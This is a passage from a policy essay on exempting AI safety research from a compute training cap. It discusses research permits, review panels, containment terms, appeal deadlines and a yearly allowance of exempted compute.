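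A model that is safer in one respect can be more dangerous in another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some ways of aligning AI could raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a model that reliably does what its user wants will also do so for a malicious user. *Position* (2026) warns that governments could use alignment methods for censorship. It still opposes stopping alignment research, because badly aligned chatbots have already been involved in reported suicides and the harm could grow as AI systems act with less supervision.

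Opponents of special treatment also argue that a limit on training helps safety research even without an exemption, because scientists get more time with existing models. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a simple example. If companies develop AI twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with the systems at each level before better ones replace them. This argument is persuasive for evaluation and interpretability, which need few new large models, but extra time with existing models doesn't help a researcher who has to train a new one to learn how a particular training method changes it.

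Nobody has measured well how much safety work contributes to capability. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, examined how much this contribution matters in a mathematical model of one AI company. The company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, and a regulator has to fix the shares before knowing how well safety research works. Gan tried 13 versions of the technology. In the ten where safety work did not advance capability, not knowing how well safety research works raised the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points over the best informed choice.

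The penalty was much larger if safety work might also advance capability, reaching 5.9 points in one main case. Knowing beforehand whether it did would have removed that penalty completely, but knowing whether safety research was unusually unproductive would not have reduced it. The overlap also had a benefit in this model: moving compute to safety research delayed progress less, so an informed regulator would have moved more. These figures depend on assumed risks, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, so they are a reason to measure the overlap, not a forecast.

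The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, doubts that regulators could separate safety research from capabilities research. Its *How to pace the US frontier* says that most research will probably be a mixture of the two, and that companies know much more about it than any official. The group would require companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety research and publish the code and results. A company that used this compute to improve its products would pay for all of it but share the benefit with its competitors. In its projection, the group assumes that using 25 percent of compute for safety research would advance capabilities as much as using another 5 percent directly for capabilities research.

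Publication is a clever substitute for judging motives, but it suits a law that slows progress better than one that bans it. Under a training cap, publishing a more efficient method helps everyone get more capability from a run below the threshold. The treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also avoids judging motives, but does so by making no exception for safety work in its research restrictions. A safety group that found a more efficient training method by accident would face the same restrictions as a company looking for one.

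Safety researchers have a good case for a faster decision and free access to public computers, but a much weaker one for skipping the review. The risks of the safety study depend on what the finished model can do and who can obtain it, and would be the same if the group had trained it for profit.

### What a research permit would contain

With a size limit of 10^23 FLOP, only the genome model, the safety study and the company's model would need permits. The ministry that funds a project should not also assess it. Germany's research ministry showed the problem with this when it decided on its own iron experiment. A standing panel could include specialists in AI training and computer security, with a virologist added for the genome model. Independent members would be hard to find, because many of the people who understand frontier training work for the companies that would apply.

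The panel would need to judge applications on questions that applicants can answer with evidence. The ocean rules and the whaling judgment suggest asking why a smaller or existing model would not be enough, and whether the amount of compute is reasonable for the stated aim. The safety group might have to show, for example, that the behaviour it wants to study does not appear with a tenth of the post-training. *Misalignment or misuse?* recommends that technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of whether the method could help malicious users. The panel could ask for the same assessment before training, and for an estimate of how much more capable the training would make the model.

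*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) distinguishes ordinary AI research, which shows what a system can do on average, from safety research, which has to show what nobody can make it do, even in the worst case. In safety research, the 0.1 percent of cases that failed therefore matter more than a score of 99.9 percent. To show that it plans a serious safety experiment, an applicant could name the harmful behaviour it hopes to rule out and the tests that would reveal if the behaviour is still possible. A company could attach such a plan to a commercial run too, so the panel should treat a missing plan as a reason to refuse the exemption, but a good plan should not be enough to grant it.

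For the two scientific projects, the terms might look like this:

| Term | Safety study | Genome model |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3 × 10^22 FLOP first, the rest after a review | 2 × 10^24 FLOP, with tests after each quarter |
| Data and method | As declared, with a list of permitted small changes | No genomes of viruses that infect humans |
| Containment | No internet access; named staff only; deletion after a year | Parameters stay on site until a separate decision on release |
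| Publication | All findings, including failures; sensitive methods go only to the panel | All findings; parameters only if the panel allows release |

The list of small changes comes from a proposal by Scher and colleagues, in which inspectors would approve some modifications in advance and the developer would report to them when it makes one. Without the list, researchers would have to reapply whenever they corrected an ordinary fault. Containment has to cover the model's output as well as its parameters, to prevent distillation. Before the genome model is released, testers should also try to restore its missing knowledge by fine-tuning it on viral data, as other researchers did with Evo 2.

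Containment also applies to the panel's own staff, who would see confidential code and perhaps patient records. Scher and colleagues propose that the agency's staff view training data under supervision, that their access be logged, and that inspectors be forbidden to take storage devices away. They also propose that governments set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries. A safety group that happened to discover a much more efficient training method could then tell the authorities without publishing it or breaking the law by possessing it.

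The Planned Obsolescence blog post *total research transparency would be nice* favours full openness so that people could learn which developments are frightening and stop them. The AI Futures Project would allow some redactions, such as code that reveals a model's design, because companies would otherwise avoid using their best models in safety experiments. Researchers could ask outside auditors for further redactions, but the auditors would ensure that any progress in capabilities became public. A permit under a training cap would have to reverse that last rule. The applicant would publish its safety findings but disclose any method that made training more efficient only to the panel.

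If a laboratory already has its chips, a 30-day wait for approval that leaves 1,000 H100s idle costs about $700,000 at the price used here, half as much as training the genome model. Universities can usually apply months ahead, when they request funding, so giving the panel 30 days to decide on runs up to 10^24 FLOP and 90 days for larger ones would be workable. If the panel missed its deadline, the application could pass to the appeal body, which would have two weeks to decide. Automatic approval would reward applicants who submitted more material than the panel could read, and automatic refusal would let the panel block projects by doing nothing.

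That body should have no members in common with the panel and should receive the panel's reasons in writing. It would also hear appeals against orders to pause a run. The run would stay paused during the appeal, because wrongly letting it continue might be impossible to reverse, whereas a mistaken pause costs money. The law could give outside parties, such as a neighbouring state or a public-health agency, a similar right to challenge approvals. Otherwise only refusals would be reviewed, and the panel would learn that approving is easier.

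Finally, the law should limit the total amount of exempted training, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with its one-tonne ceiling. The AI Futures Project uses similar reasoning for its proposed requirement that companies devote a minimum share of their compute to safety. The share would start at about 5 percent, low enough to be tolerable even if a company spent it all on capabilities, and rise to about 25 percent if the results were good. A permit system would instead use such a share as a cap on exempted training.

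With a worldwide allowance of 10^25 FLOP a year above the size limit, the panel could approve five genome models or 33 safety studies a year. The company's model would use 50 years' worth of the allowance. Like the size limit, the allowance would have to shrink as algorithms improve.

A fixed allowance is easier to check than a percentage of each company's compute. Anthropic has estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety. But Gan notes that the estimate relies on best-effort labels for a single week, and that the company plans its compute as a whole, not by task. Under a fixed allowance, the panel only has to add up the permits it has issued. Unused amounts should lapse at the end of each year. Otherwise, a laboratory could save up many small permits for one very large run.
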